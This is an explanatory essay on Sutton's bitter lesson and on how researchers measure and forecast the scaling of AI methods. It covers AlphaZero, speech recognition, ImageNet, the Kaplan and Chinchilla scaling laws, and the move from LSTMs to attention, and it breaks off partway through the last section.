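# Scalability and the Bitter Lesson as Predictors of Which AI Methods Last

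## What does the bitter lesson claim?

The bitter lesson is a claim about the history of artificial intelligence, named after a short essay that the computer scientist Richard Sutton published online on 13 March 2019. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) argued that over seventy years of research, general methods that could use more computation had ended up far ahead of methods built on researchers' own understanding of a problem. He called the lesson bitter because researchers had usually wanted the losing approach to win.

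New AI methods appear every year, and most of them fade. If Sutton is right about why some have lasted, his argument might help people identify lasting methods early, which would be very useful when deciding what to work on. Whether it can do so depends on exactly what he claims.

### Some vocabulary

Most of the methods at issue today are neural networks. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training adjusts these parameters using a score, called the loss, that measures how wrong the network's outputs are.

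AlphaZero, a program that the AI company DeepMind built to play board games, makes a compact example. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe a network that takes in a board position and puts out a list **p** of probabilities for the possible moves, along with a number *v* that estimates the result of the game. The program plays against itself, looking ahead through possible continuations before each move, and this look-ahead yields an improved list of move probabilities, **π**. At the end of the game the rules give the actual result *z*, which is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. The loss is then

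$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top} \log \mathbf{p} + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The squared difference grows when the network mispredicts the result. The logarithm term grows when the network's preferred moves differ from those the look-ahead found. The remaining term discourages large parameter values (θ is the set of all parameters, and *c* sets how much their size matters). Each training step adjusts every parameter slightly to lower *l*, and DeepMind ran 700,000 of these steps.

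All this takes a lot of compute, which is the amount of calculation used to train or run a model. Researchers measure it in floating-point operations, or FLOPs. For AlphaZero, DeepMind used 5,000 specialised chips to generate practice games and another 64 to train the networks on them.

Every neural network has inductive biases, which are assumptions within a learning method that make it favour some solutions over others before it sees data. AlphaZero's network, for example, was convolutional, meaning that it applied the same small pattern detectors all over the board. That suits Go, where the rules are the same everywhere on the board. It arguably suits chess less well, since a pawn can advance two squares only from its starting rank. Sutton's essay is about what happens to hand-built structure, meaning the inductive biases that researchers design from their own knowledge of a problem.

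A system with a low loss may still not do what people want. This hardly matters for AlphaZero, because people only wanted it to win, but it matters a good deal for systems with wider uses. Alignment is the work of making such systems act as intended and checking whether they do.

### Sutton's argument

Sutton starts from the price of computation, which has fallen exponentially for decades. It is still falling, though not smoothly. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field, estimates that the performance per dollar of AI chips has grown by about 49% a year since 2023. Nearly all of that growth came after mid-2024, when buyers moved to a new generation of chips. Rental prices can also rise for a while. Scott (2026) reported in the *Foreign Policy Journal* that the cloud company Nebius was raising its hourly rates for four Nvidia chips by 17% to 21% from October 2026. This unevenness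 doesn't undermine Sutton's argument, which only requires compute to become much cheaper over a period of years.

A research project usually ends before much more compute becomes available, so about the only way to do better within it is to build in knowledge of the problem. Sutton writes that this always helps in the short term, but that the gains later level off and the built-in knowledge starts to hinder further progress. One reason he gives is that researchers who spend time encoding knowledge have less time for other approaches and grow attached to what they have built. Another is that built-in knowledge tends to complicate a method, which makes it harder to run with a thousand times the compute.

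Meanwhile, compute has become abundant, and someone using a simpler method gets better results. Sutton names search and learning as two families of methods that seem able to use unlimited compute. Search means examining many possible continuations or solutions and keeping the best. Learning means improving a system from data or experience. With more compute, a search can always look further ahead, and a learning system can always be made larger and trained for longer.

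Sutton concedes that knowledge and computation "need not run counter to each other", although in practice they tend to. A hand-built assumption that still let a method use more compute would therefore not be a counterexample. This is in slight tension with the essay's ending, where he tells researchers to stop building in simple ideas about space, objects, multiple agents or symmetries, and to build in only the methods that can discover such things.

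### The four cases

In 1997 IBM's chess machine Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Sutton attributes the win to massive search on special hardware and treats it as a defeat for computer-chess researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. Schaeffer (2001), in *A Gamut of Games*, reported that Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second, while Kasparov examined two. But Deep Blue also used a lot of chess knowledge. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001), three of its builders, list a complex evaluation function (the formula that scores a position) and a database of grandmaster games among the reasons for its success. The match is therefore weaker evidence against hand-built knowledge than Sutton's summary suggests.

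AlphaZero gave a clearer example twenty years later. It played Stockfish, a champion program that scored positions using human-designed features, such as king safety and pawn structure, and searched using rules of thumb specific to chess. AlphaZero started with only the rules of the game. Over 100 games it won 28, drew 72 and lost none, while examining 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million. Learning had beaten hand-written knowledge, and with less search during play, because AlphaZero had already used its compute in training.

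Go remained hard for computers for longer, because a player has about 200 possible moves each turn and nobody could write a good formula for who was ahead. According to *The Grand Challenge of Computer Go*, the strongest classical programs reached 6 kyu on a popular Go server. Programs using Monte Carlo tree search, which judges a move by playing out many partly random games from it and counting the wins, reached 4 dan, nine ranks higher. These programs still used human knowledge. MoGo, for example, picked its random moves from among those that expert patterns recommended.

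DeepMind's AlphaGo, which learned from human games before playing against itself, beat the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues report in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* that after three days of training it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee. They also trained a second network of the same design to imitate expert moves, and the comparison between the two is probably the cleanest evidence for Sutton's pattern in any of the four cases. The imitating network was stronger at the start and remained better at predicting what human experts would play, but the self-taught player overtook it within 24 hours and ended up much stronger.

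The speech recognition case begins in 1971, when a study group led by the AI pioneer Allen Newell recommended using six levels of knowledge, from acoustics to meaning. The American defence research agency DARPA funded several groups to try this. *A Historical Perspective of Speech Recognition* (Huang, Baker and Reddy, 2014) describes three of the systems built at Carnegie Mellon University. Hearsay had a separate module for each kind of expertise, and the modules cooperated. Dragon and Harpy instead used a single, simpler method, the hidden Markov model, which treats speech as the observable output of a hidden sequence of states, each depending only on the one before. Linguists and AI experts doubted that such a crude model could handle language, but it became the standard approach. Deep neural networks later replaced part of it and reduced errors further.

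Baker and Reddy helped to build these systems, so their account is partly that of the winners. It complicates Sutton's version in one respect, because the designers kept the six levels of knowledge, representing each as a hidden Markov process and nesting these processes inside one another. The simpler approach also did not take decades to succeed. According to the Computer History Museum's *Audrey, Alexa, Hal, and More*, Harpy met DARPA's challenge of recognising 1,000 words by the 1976 deadline, using a new search technique that pursued only the most promising guesses.

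*ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) reports yearly results from the ImageNet contest, in which computer vision programs label photographs from 1,000 categories. An answer counts as correct if the right label is among five guesses. The winners of 2010 and 2011 turned each photograph into features designed by people (SIFT, which summarises the edges in a small patch, is the best known) and trained a fairly simple classifier on them. Their error rates were 28.2% and 25.8%. In 2012 a team from Toronto entered a convolutional network with 60 million parameters that worked directly from pixel colours. Its error rate was 16.4%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. By 2014 the best entry had an error rate of 6.7%.

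Sutton says that the field has discarded the old features and that modern networks keep only convolution and certain kinds of invariance. But convolution is itself hand-built structure, and the winning methods used it. The old features also did not disappear immediately. The 2013 winner in object detection, the task of locating every object in a picture, still used hand-designed colour descriptors, with a convolutional network rescoring the results.

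### Booms, and what outlasts them

The contest also had a method boom, a period in which many researchers take up a new method and publish variants of it. In 2013, 24 teams entered, compared with 21 in the previous three years combined, and the vast majority used deep convolutional networks. In 2014, 36 teams entered, and almost all of them used these networks.

Popularity of this kind is weak evidence that a method will last. To endure, a method has to remain in the strongest working systems after the boom ends, in its original form or a modified one. Monte Carlo tree search endured from MoGo to AlphaGo Zero, even though DeepMind's researchers removed the random playouts that had given it its name. Fisher vectors, a statistical summary of hand-designed image features, performed strongly in every ImageNet contest from 2010 to 2014, but by 2014 the best image classifiers no longer relied on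 them.

### Three claims under one name

People cite the essay for at least three different claims. The most extreme is that only scale matters. Sutton comes close to this when he writes that "the only thing that matters in the long run is the leveraging of computation", and so does Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), which describes AI progress as a story "dominated by scale". Taken literally, the claim is false even in Sutton's own cases, because some of the gains came from design changes that people had to think of. When DeepMind's researchers replaced the older AlphaGo network with a newer design and trained both on the same games, playing strength rose by over 600 Elo points. A 200-point gap means that the stronger player wins about three games in four. Merging two separate networks into one added around 600 more points.

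A more modest claim is that general methods beat hand-built ones as compute grows. The four cases are about this claim, which still allows for large differences among general methods. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) accepts the claim but distinguishes the generality of a method from the breadth of its task. "General" describes how little knowledge of the subject the designers build into a method, so a general method can still have a very narrow task. The designers of a protein-folding system may need to know less and less about proteins, yet the system still benefits from working only on proteins.

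The cases support this modest claim reasonably well, with the qualifications above. But Sutton chose them knowing how they had ended, and we cannot tell from four successes how many general methods used a lot of compute and failed. Critics responded quickly, including the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who published *A Better Lesson* within a week (Brooks, 2019). Sutton has since questioned whether large language models, which learn to predict text, belong on the list.

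The essay can also be read as advising researchers to back methods whose results keep improving as compute and data grow. This is the scaling test, and some researchers use it. For example, *SimpleEvol* (2026), which presents a system in which language models invent problem-solving procedures, cites the bitter lesson as a reason to put a simple loop around the model instead of elaborate hand-crafted machinery. The simple loop is expected to gain more as the models improve.

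The advice to choose methods that keep improving with compute does not follow from the historical claim that general methods win. The historical claim sorts methods by how much human knowledge went into them, while the scaling test sorts them by how much they improve as compute grows. A hand-built method might keep improving and so pass the test, and a perfectly general method might stall. The test is attractive because it calls for a measurement. Silver and colleagues made one for AlphaZero when they gave it and Stockfish increasing amounts of thinking time per move. AlphaZero gained more from the extra time, contrary to the common belief that Stockfish's alpha-beta search suited chess better than AlphaZero's Monte Carlo tree search.

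### What would make it a prediction

The scaling test counts as a prediction only if someone applies it before the outcome is known, sets a deadline for it, and accepts in advance that some results would show it to be wrong. Sutton's essay does not meet this standard. It gives its timing in phrases like "in the long run" and "a slightly longer time than a typical research project", and by his account the pattern reached Go twenty years later than chess. Because the timing is so vague, a defender can always say, when a hand-built method is still ahead, that compute has not caught up with it yet.

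A forecast about speech recognition offers a better model because anyone could check it in 1986. Raj Reddy predicted in 1976 that within ten years it would be possible to build a system for recognising connected speech for $20,000. It took longer than that, but the technology eventually cost far less, and many phones now include it for free.

A usable forecast that one method will overtake another as compute grows has to name an amount of compute as well as a year, because the growth rate can change. It also has to name the rival methods and the task for comparing them. Suppose someone forecasts that the change will happen once researchers can use ten times as much compute. Epoch AI finds that the compute for training frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and at that rate the tenfold increase takes less than a year and a half. But most of that growth comes from rising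 budgets. If budgets stayed flat and only the chips improved, at 49% a year, the same increase would take nearly six years. The forecast has failed if researchers reach the named amount of compute by the named year and the favoured method is still behind.

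## How is scalability measured, and can small experiments reveal it?

To measure how a method scales, researchers train it several times with increasing amounts of compute, record the loss each time and fit a curve to the results. To apply the scaling test, they then extend the curve to amounts of compute that nobody has used yet.

### Constants and exponents

The usual curve is a power law with a floor:

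$$L(C) = L_0 + a\,C^{-g}$$

Here *L*(*C*) is the loss after training with compute *C*. The floor *L*₀ is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute. Language models have a floor well above zero because text is partly unpredictable. The rest, *a*·*C*^(−*g*), is the excess loss. The constant *a* is the excess loss at one unit of compute, and the scaling exponent *g* determines how fast the excess loss falls as compute grows. Each doubling of compute removes about 3% of the excess loss if *g* = 0.05 and about 7% if *g* = 0.10.

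A lower constant gives a method the same percentage advantage at every scale, while a higher exponent gives it an advantage that grows with scale. In these terms, Sutton's claim is roughly that hand-built knowledge improves the constant but worsens the exponent or raises the floor.

Suppose method A has an excess loss of 1.0·*C*^(−0.05) and method B has 1.5·*C*^(−0.10), where *C* counts multiples of the starting compute. B's excess loss starts 50% higher. The curves meet where *C*^0.05 = 1.5, which gives *C* = 1.5^20, or about 3,300. But if B's exponent is really 0.08, the exponents differ by only 0.03, and the crossing moves to 1.5^(1/0.03), or about 740,000 times the starting compute.

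| Compute (multiple of start) | A | B, exponent 0.10 | B, exponent 0.08 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 100 | 0.79 | 0.95 | 1.04 |
| 3,300 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| 740,000 | 0.51 | 0.39 | 0.51 |

The two versions of B are hard to tell apart early on, because their excess losses differ by less than 5% after a tenfold increase in compute. But if compute grows fivefold a year, the rate Epoch AI measured, one version overtakes A after five years and the other after more than eight.

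The example also understates the difficulty of forecasting, because it assumes that both methods have the same floor and that we know it. Researchers have to estimate the floor from the same runs as the constant and the exponent, and an error in one estimate distorts the others. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) adds that the effect of an error in the exponent grows with the logarithm of the distance between the forecast and the largest pilot run. If the floors differ, the method with the lower floor eventually performs better, whatever the constants and exponents are.

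### Compute-equivalent gain

A difference in loss is hard to interpret, so researchers often translate it into compute. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) defines the compute-equivalent gain of an improvement as the factor by which training compute would have to grow to have the same effect. Davidson and colleagues used this measure to compare ways of improving a trained model, such as teaching it to use a web browser, and estimated that most helped more than a fivefold increase in training compute would.

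The gain can vary with the amount of compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a function *f*(*C*) such that the new method with compute *C*/*f*(*C*) does as well as the old one with *C*. For B against A, with B's exponent at 0.10, this gives *f*(*C*) = √*C*/58. At the starting compute (*C* = 1), B needs 58 times as much compute as A to do equally well. At 3,300 times the starting compute the gain is 1, and at a million times it is about 17, with both methods unchanged. If only the constant differs, the gain is the same at every level of compute, and it can be large even when the change in loss looks small. With *g* = 0.05, cutting the excess loss by 10% is equivalent to using about eight times the compute.

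Most of the improvements that Gundlach and colleagues tested were of this constant kind. They studied small versions of the Transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, and found that most individual changes since 2017 gave a gain of less than a factor of two. Measured against an older type of network, all the changes together gave a factor of 7.9, well below the 21.7 that multiplying the separate gains would have given. The clearest case of a better exponent was the move to the Transformer itself. Gundlach and colleagues warn that a method with a better exponent may look unimpressive or even harmful in small experiments, so researchers without much compute could miss it.

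### Rankings that changed with size

Researchers have often compared new designs at only one or two sizes. Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022) showed how risky that was in *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*. They trained more than 100 models of ten architectures, from 15 million to 40 billion parameters, on the same English web text and tested them on language-understanding tasks.

One was the Evolved Transformer, a variant that an automated search had discovered. At the smallest size it had a slightly lower loss than the plain Transformer (2.45 against 2.47), but at the largest size its loss was higher (1.55 against 1.49). Another was Performer, which uses a cheaper approximation of attention, the operation by which a Transformer relates each word to the others. From the "base" to the "large" size, Performer's perplexity score improved by 2.7%, compared with 8.4% for the plain Transformer.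 (Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next word. The score here is its logarithm, which is the same thing as the loss.)

Tay and colleagues fitted a straight line to each architecture's results and found that the plain Transformer improved fastest with compute. However, a variant, the mixture-of-softmaxes Transformer, had a lower loss at all five sizes despite its shallower slope. Its lead shrank from 0.10 to 0.04, and its largest version used nearly twice as much compute as the plain model's, so the plain model might well have overtaken it with further scaling.

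I trust the changes in ranking more than the slopes. The main comparison had at most five sizes per architecture, and the researchers say they scaled up the largest Switch Transformer badly. They also gave every model the same number of training steps, so the bigger models did not get more text. The most influential scaling law of the time had been wrong about how much text a bigger model should get.

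### Kaplan's law and its correction

Training a language model takes roughly 6*ND* FLOPs, where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. A developer with a fixed budget therefore has to choose between a bigger model and more text.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that the best model size grows as *C*^0.73 and the best amount of text only as *C*^0.27, where *C* is the amount of compute. By this finding, a developer with ten times the compute should make the model more than five times larger but use less than twice as much text. Developers mostly made their models larger. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, and both learned from about 300 billion tokens.

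Two years later, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted a different law to over 400 models, the largest with more than 16 billion parameters:

$$L(N,D) = L_0 + \frac{a_N}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{a_D}{D^{\beta}}$$

The two terms are the losses from having too small a model and too little text. Minimising their sum for a fixed amount of compute, *C* = 6*ND*, makes the best model size *N* proportional to *C*^(β/(α+β)) and gives the excess loss a scaling exponent of *g* = αβ/(α+β). Since α and β came out nearly equal, model size and text should grow at about the same rate, each by a factor of 3.2 when compute grows tenfold.

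This implied that Gopher was four times too large for the compute used to train it. Unlike Sutton's claim, this was a proper prediction, and DeepMind tested it by using about the same compute to train Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla beat Gopher across a wide range of tasks, and it scored 67.5% on MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, more than seven points higher than Gopher.

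Hoffmann and colleagues' explanation of Kaplan's mistake held up less well. They blamed the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Developers usually lower it gradually during a run, and Kaplan's group had used the same schedule for runs of every length. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, reproduced the original set-up and then changed one thing at a time, using over 900 runs. The table gives the exponent for the best model size after each change, on one of their two datasets.

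| Set-up | Exponent for model size |
|---|---|
| Kaplan's set-up, reproduced | 0.84 |
| Also count the compute used by the last layer | 0.71 |
| Also shorten the warm-up for small models | 0.60 |
| Also match the learning-rate schedule to each run | 0.57 |
| Tune batch size and other settings for each model size, with a constant learning rate after warm-up | 0.50 |

Matching the schedule made little difference, and the final set-up reached the Chinchilla value without gradually lowering the learning rate. The other changes mattered because each corrected an error that was worst in the smallest models. Ignoring the last layer understated the compute of the largest models by about 10% and of the smallest by about 90%. The warm-up, during which the learning rate rises from near zero, was so long that small models could train on their ideal amount of text before it ended. The batches were also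 so large that small models got only a few hundred training steps. Because these errors varied with model size, they changed the slope of the fitted line and produced a false exponent, whereas an error that was the same at every size would only have shifted the line.

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, reached a similar diagnosis mostly by algebra. They took the Chinchilla formula, left out the parameters that turn words into numbers (as Kaplan's group had), and simulated models of the sizes Kaplan's group had trained. This gave exponents of 0.74 to 0.78. They then trained five models with fewer than 5 million parameters each. The exponent was 0.74 when they left out the word-to-number parameters and 0.49 when they counted them. So very small runs could have given the right answer in 2020 if Kaplan's group had counted those parameters too.

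The floor, *L*₀, also affected the exponent. Kaplan's formula for loss against compute had no floor, and its exponent was 0.057, while a reanalysis of the Chinchilla data with a floor gives 0.178. Pearce and Song could roughly recover the low figure by dropping the floor and making the same changes in counting and size. Exponents from different papers are therefore comparable only if they come from the same formula and the same way of counting compute.

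The mistake also made little difference at the scale where Kaplan's group made it. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the correction was equivalent to having 3.7 times as much compute at 2023 budgets, but that the two recipes are about equally efficient in the range that Kaplan's group tested. Repeating the original experiments more carefully at the same sizes might have revealed the wrong exponent, but models trained with the mistaken recipe would have performed hardly any worse than models trained with the corrected one.

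### Predicting large runs today

Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, argue that most failures of small experiments come from poor tuning of hyperparameters, the settings, such as the learning rate, that a developer chooses before training. With 4 or 16 random settings per model size, they found no usable scaling law. With 64 the law was visible but imprecise, and they needed 256 to get an accurate one. Small models are more sensitive to these settings than large ones. About 8% of random settings came close to the best result at 4 million parameters, compared with 28% at 134 million.

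With proper tuning, a law fitted to models with 4 to 34 million parameters also held for one with 268 million, eight times the size of the largest model in the fit and about 60 times the compute. At larger scales, curves fitted to independent samples of runs diverged, mainly because their estimates of the floor varied so much.

Lourie and colleagues then tried the approach on a question that had taken the field nearly three years to settle. The question was whether a transformer's normalisation layers, which keep the numbers inside the network within a manageable range, should go before each processing step ("pre-norm") or after it ("post-norm"). Pre-norm won in practice. In the small experiments, it was easier to tune and scaled better over the sizes tested. But when they extended the curves, post-norm eventually won if each design had its own floor, while pre-norm stayed ahead if the two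 shared one. They chose pre-norm by weighing several kinds of evidence, which seems sensible, though they already knew the right answer.

Applying settings tuned on small models to a large one is another source of error. *On the Nonlinearity of Learning Rate Scaling for LLM Training* (2026) finds that the best learning rate follows a straight line on logarithmic axes only over a limited range, though developers often assume the line continues. Optimizers, the rules that turn the loss into parameter changes, present a similar problem. *Survey of Optimizers* (2026) reports that the gains from one promising family shrink as models grow, and that rankings change with the length of training. A single curve against compute can therefore mislead, because a method may scale well with model size but badly with data.

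For a single method, though, forecasts of loss have become quite accurate. In particle physics, *Predict before you train* (2026) reports a law fitted to runs of at most 3×10¹⁸ FLOPs. Its predictions for five models trained afterward were off by at most 0.66%. *ArchSpace* (2026) fixed its law for language models before making longer runs at a billion parameters. One of these used about 130 tokens per parameter, while the longest run of that size used to fit the law had about 10. The average error was about 1%.

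The choice of formula can matter as much as the runs. In *Skaling*, Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) found that the Chinchilla formula becomes inaccurate when a model is very large or very small for its data. They raised the sum of its two excess terms to a fitted power *k*, so that the benefit of more text could depend on the size of the model. They tested both formulas on three held-out runs of about 10²² FLOPs, ten times the largest run in their main set. The Chinchilla formula was off by 5.2% on average and theirs by 0.7%. When they fitted the formulas only to low-compute runs, which together used about a fifteenth of the compute of one held-out run, the errors rose to 14.6% and 1.2%. On a second collection of runs, the new formula's advantage in long-range predictions almost disappeared when both were fitted to the full set (2.3% against 2.5%), but remained large when they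 were fitted only to the low-compute runs.

### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training favours the attempts that score well, now takes a growing share of compute. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent over 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip) on finding out whether its results are predictable. They measured the share of held-out maths problems that a model solved. Since this can't exceed 1, they fitted an S-shaped curve instead of a power law:

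$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{R_{\max} - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^{b}}$$

The solved share starts at *R*₀ and levels off at the ceiling *R*max. It reaches half of its total gain at *C*mid, and *b* sets how steeply the curve rises.

Methods that led early often had lower performance ceilings, a pattern that Khatri and colleagues link to the bitter lesson. Small batches of problems gave faster progress at first, but large batches overtook them. Letting the model write up to 32,000 tokens per problem instead of 14,000 slowed progress initially but raised the ceiling. More precise arithmetic in the last layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61 in one comparison.

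A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of the longest run closely matched its course up to 100,000. For a larger model, the first 16,000 hours were enough to predict the curve up to 45,000. Three repeats of the same recipe gave ceilings within about 0.02 of each other, so a smaller difference between two methods is weak evidence that one is better. These predictions are useful, but they extend a run already under way by only a factor of two or three. They don't show that a small model's curve would predict the ceiling of a much larger one.

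### When loss is a poor guide

Loss is itself a proxy, since people usually care about what a model can do. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reviewed existing data and found that task performance closely followed a simple trend in only 39% of cases. In *ArchSpace*, the recipe with the lowest loss did not have the best task scores.

Loss is partly defensible as a measure because models trained on the same data tend to have similar abilities when their losses are equal. The pre-norm and post-norm models fit this pattern, but they are similar designs. Tay and colleagues' results include an exception, the largest MLP-Mixer, which mixes information between words without attention. It had the same loss as the second-largest plain Transformer, 1.61, but scored 58.9 on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, while the Transformer scored 78.3.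 Loss seems reasonable for comparing variants of one design but much less reliable for comparing very different designs, where the scaling test would be most useful.

Testing the abilities directly doesn't solve the problem, because small models may not have them yet. According to *Physics of Language Models* (2026), some reasoning scores stay close to random guessing even at 8 billion parameters after ordinary pretraining, so equal scores may only mean that the experiment can't distinguish two architectures. It recommends artificial tasks that teach a skill throughout training, where differences show up in models with fewer than 100 million parameters. Researchers would still need to check whether a lead on these tasks carries over to ordinary use.

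### How far ahead, and with what error

For one well-tuned method and a fixed kind of data, small runs can currently predict loss at roughly 10 to 100 times the compute of the largest pilot run, often to within about 1%. Even a 1% error matters, because in the reanalysed Chinchilla law, with a floor of 1.82 and an exponent of 0.178, cutting a loss of 2.0 by 1% takes nearly twice the compute. Most of the individual improvements that Gundlach and colleagues measured were equivalent to a smaller increase in compute than that. In *ArchSpace*, all the final losses in the pretraining comparison were within 1% of the best, so the forecasting error was about as large as the differences between recipes. Some of the error may cancel when two methods share it, since the predictions from the law for one of the model families were off in the same direction every time.

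The range also starts from the pilot runs, not from the largest models in the world. Videau and colleagues reached 10²² FLOPs, about a sixtieth of the compute DeepMind used to train Chinchilla in 2022. If compute keeps growing fivefold a year, a developer whose pilot runs are near the frontier could forecast perhaps three years ahead. A university group could forecast only models that larger companies surpassed long ago.

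Neither of them would show Method B overtaking, because it starts 50% worse and needs 3,300 times the compute to catch up. B would overtake within a hundredfold increase only if its exponent were about 0.14 instead of 0.10. Small experiments can therefore reveal a method that scales much better than its rivals, provided the researchers tune every method properly and the floors are similar, but these experiments will usually miss a method that starts behind and scales only somewhat better.

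## Why did attention replace recurrent networks?

The Transformer's victory over recurrent networks supports the scaling test less clearly than its better scaling exponent suggests. The fullest measurement for text came eight years after the Transformer, and attention's later record is much more mixed, both in vision and for forms of attention that need less compute on text.

### One token at a time

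Before the Transformer, most neural networks for text were recurrent. A recurrent network processes a sequence one token at a time and carries a fixed-size list of numbers, its state, from each step to the next. The state is all it retains of the earlier text. Training traces each error back through the earlier steps, and in a simple recurrent network each step multiplies the error signal by some factor. If that factor is 0.9, less than 0.003% of the signal remains after 100 steps, so the network learns almost nothing about connections between words that far apart.

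Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published a remedy in 1997, the long short-term memory network, or LSTM. In its usual modern form, it updates its memory **c** and output **h** at token *t* like this:

$$\mathbf{c}_t = \mathbf{f}_t \odot \mathbf{c}_{t-1} + \mathbf{i}_t \odot \tilde{\mathbf{c}}_t, \qquad \mathbf{h}_t = \mathbf{o}_t \odot \tanh(\mathbf{c}_t)$$

Here **c̃** is new content the network might store, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The gates **f**, **i** and **o** contain numbers between 0 and 1 that set how much old memory to keep, how much new content to add and how much of the result to output. The network computes the gates and the new content from the current token and the previous output. Suppose one entry of the memory is 0.8, its forget gate **f** is 0.9, its input gate **i** is 0.5 and the new content is −0.4. The entry becomes 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.5 × (−0.4)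 = 0.52. When the forget gate is close to 1, both the memory and the error signal pass through the step almost unchanged.

An LSTM still has to fit everything useful from the earlier text into a fixed amount of memory. It is also slow to train because the gates at each step depend on the output of the previous step, so a chip can't start on token 500 until it has finished token 499.

Attention began as a fix for the memory problem. In 2014 Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio added it to a recurrent translation network, which could then draw on every word of the source sentence while producing each word of the translation. Three years later, in *Attention Is All You Need*, Ashish Vaswani and colleagues at Google removed the recurrence and called the resulting design the Transformer.

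### How self-attention works

In self-attention, the tokens of a text exchange information directly. The network multiplies each token's list of numbers by three learned matrices to get a query **q**, a key **k** and a value **v**. The value holds the information that a token can pass on. How well one token's query matches another token's key determines how much of that information passes between them. For token *i* in a language model, the output is

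$$\mathbf{o}_i = \sum_{j \le i} w_{ij}\,\mathbf{v}_j, \qquad w_{ij} = \frac{\exp(\mathbf{q}_i \cdot \mathbf{k}_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(\mathbf{q}_i \cdot \mathbf{k}_m / \sqrt{d})}$$

The formula for the weights *w* is the softmax, which turns any list of scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. The sums stop at *i* because the model has to predict the next token without using it. Dividing by √*d*, where *d* is the number of entries in a key, keeps keys with many entries from producing scores so large that one token gets nearly all the weight.

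This example uses the three tokens "the cat slept", and the query for "slept" is (2, 0, 2, 0). The keys and values below are invented, but a real model does the same arithmetic.

| Token | Key | Query · key | Divided by √4 | Exponential | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | (0, 1, 0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 | (1, 1) |
| cat | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 4 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.67 | (10, 0) |
| slept | (1, 0, 0, 1) | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 | (0, 10) |

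The output for "slept" is the weighted sum of the values, about (6.7, 2.5). Two thirds of the weight is on "cat", so the verb's new representation contains a lot of information about its subject. Each layer of a real Transformer runs many of these operations in parallel, each with its own matrices, and then applies a small network to every token separately.

The attention formula doesn't depend on the order of tokens or the distance between them. Designers have to supply word order separately, by adding position information to the tokens or adjusting the queries and keys. In that respect, attention has less hand-built structure than an LSTM, whose design makes recent tokens easier to use than distant ones.

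### What attention gains and what it costs

During training the whole text is available from the start, so a chip can compute the queries, keys and values for all tokens at once and get every score from one large matrix multiplication. An LSTM layer needs 1,000 successive steps for a text of 1,000 tokens, while an attention layer needs only a few for a text of any length. Graphics chips happened to be very good at large matrix multiplications, so attention benefited from what the computer scientist Sara Hooker calls the hardware lottery. The advantage mostly disappears when the model generates text, because it has to produce each token before starting the next.

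However, the number of scores attention computes grows with the square of the text's length. A text of 1,000 tokens needs about 500,000 scores for each attention operation, while one of a million tokens needs about 500 billion. The model also has to store a key and a value for every earlier token while it writes. These were minor drawbacks in 2017, because researchers mostly worked with single sentences.

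Vaswani and colleagues tested the Transformer on English-to-German translation, using a standard measure of overlap with human translations. Their large model scored 28.4, while Google's earlier LSTM system had scored 24.6 with about the same estimated training compute. A smaller Transformer scored 27.3 with about a seventh of that compute. These results were strong evidence that the Transformer was better, but a comparison at one or two sizes couldn't show whether its lead would grow with scale.

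### Measuring the difference in exponents

Anson Ho and colleagues had estimated that better algorithms made training language models about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Yet the improvements that Gundlach and colleagues had tested in small models explained less than a factor of ten. To explain the gap, Gundlach's group proposed that some improvements increase efficiency much more at large scale, and tested this by training three families of models over a range of sizes.

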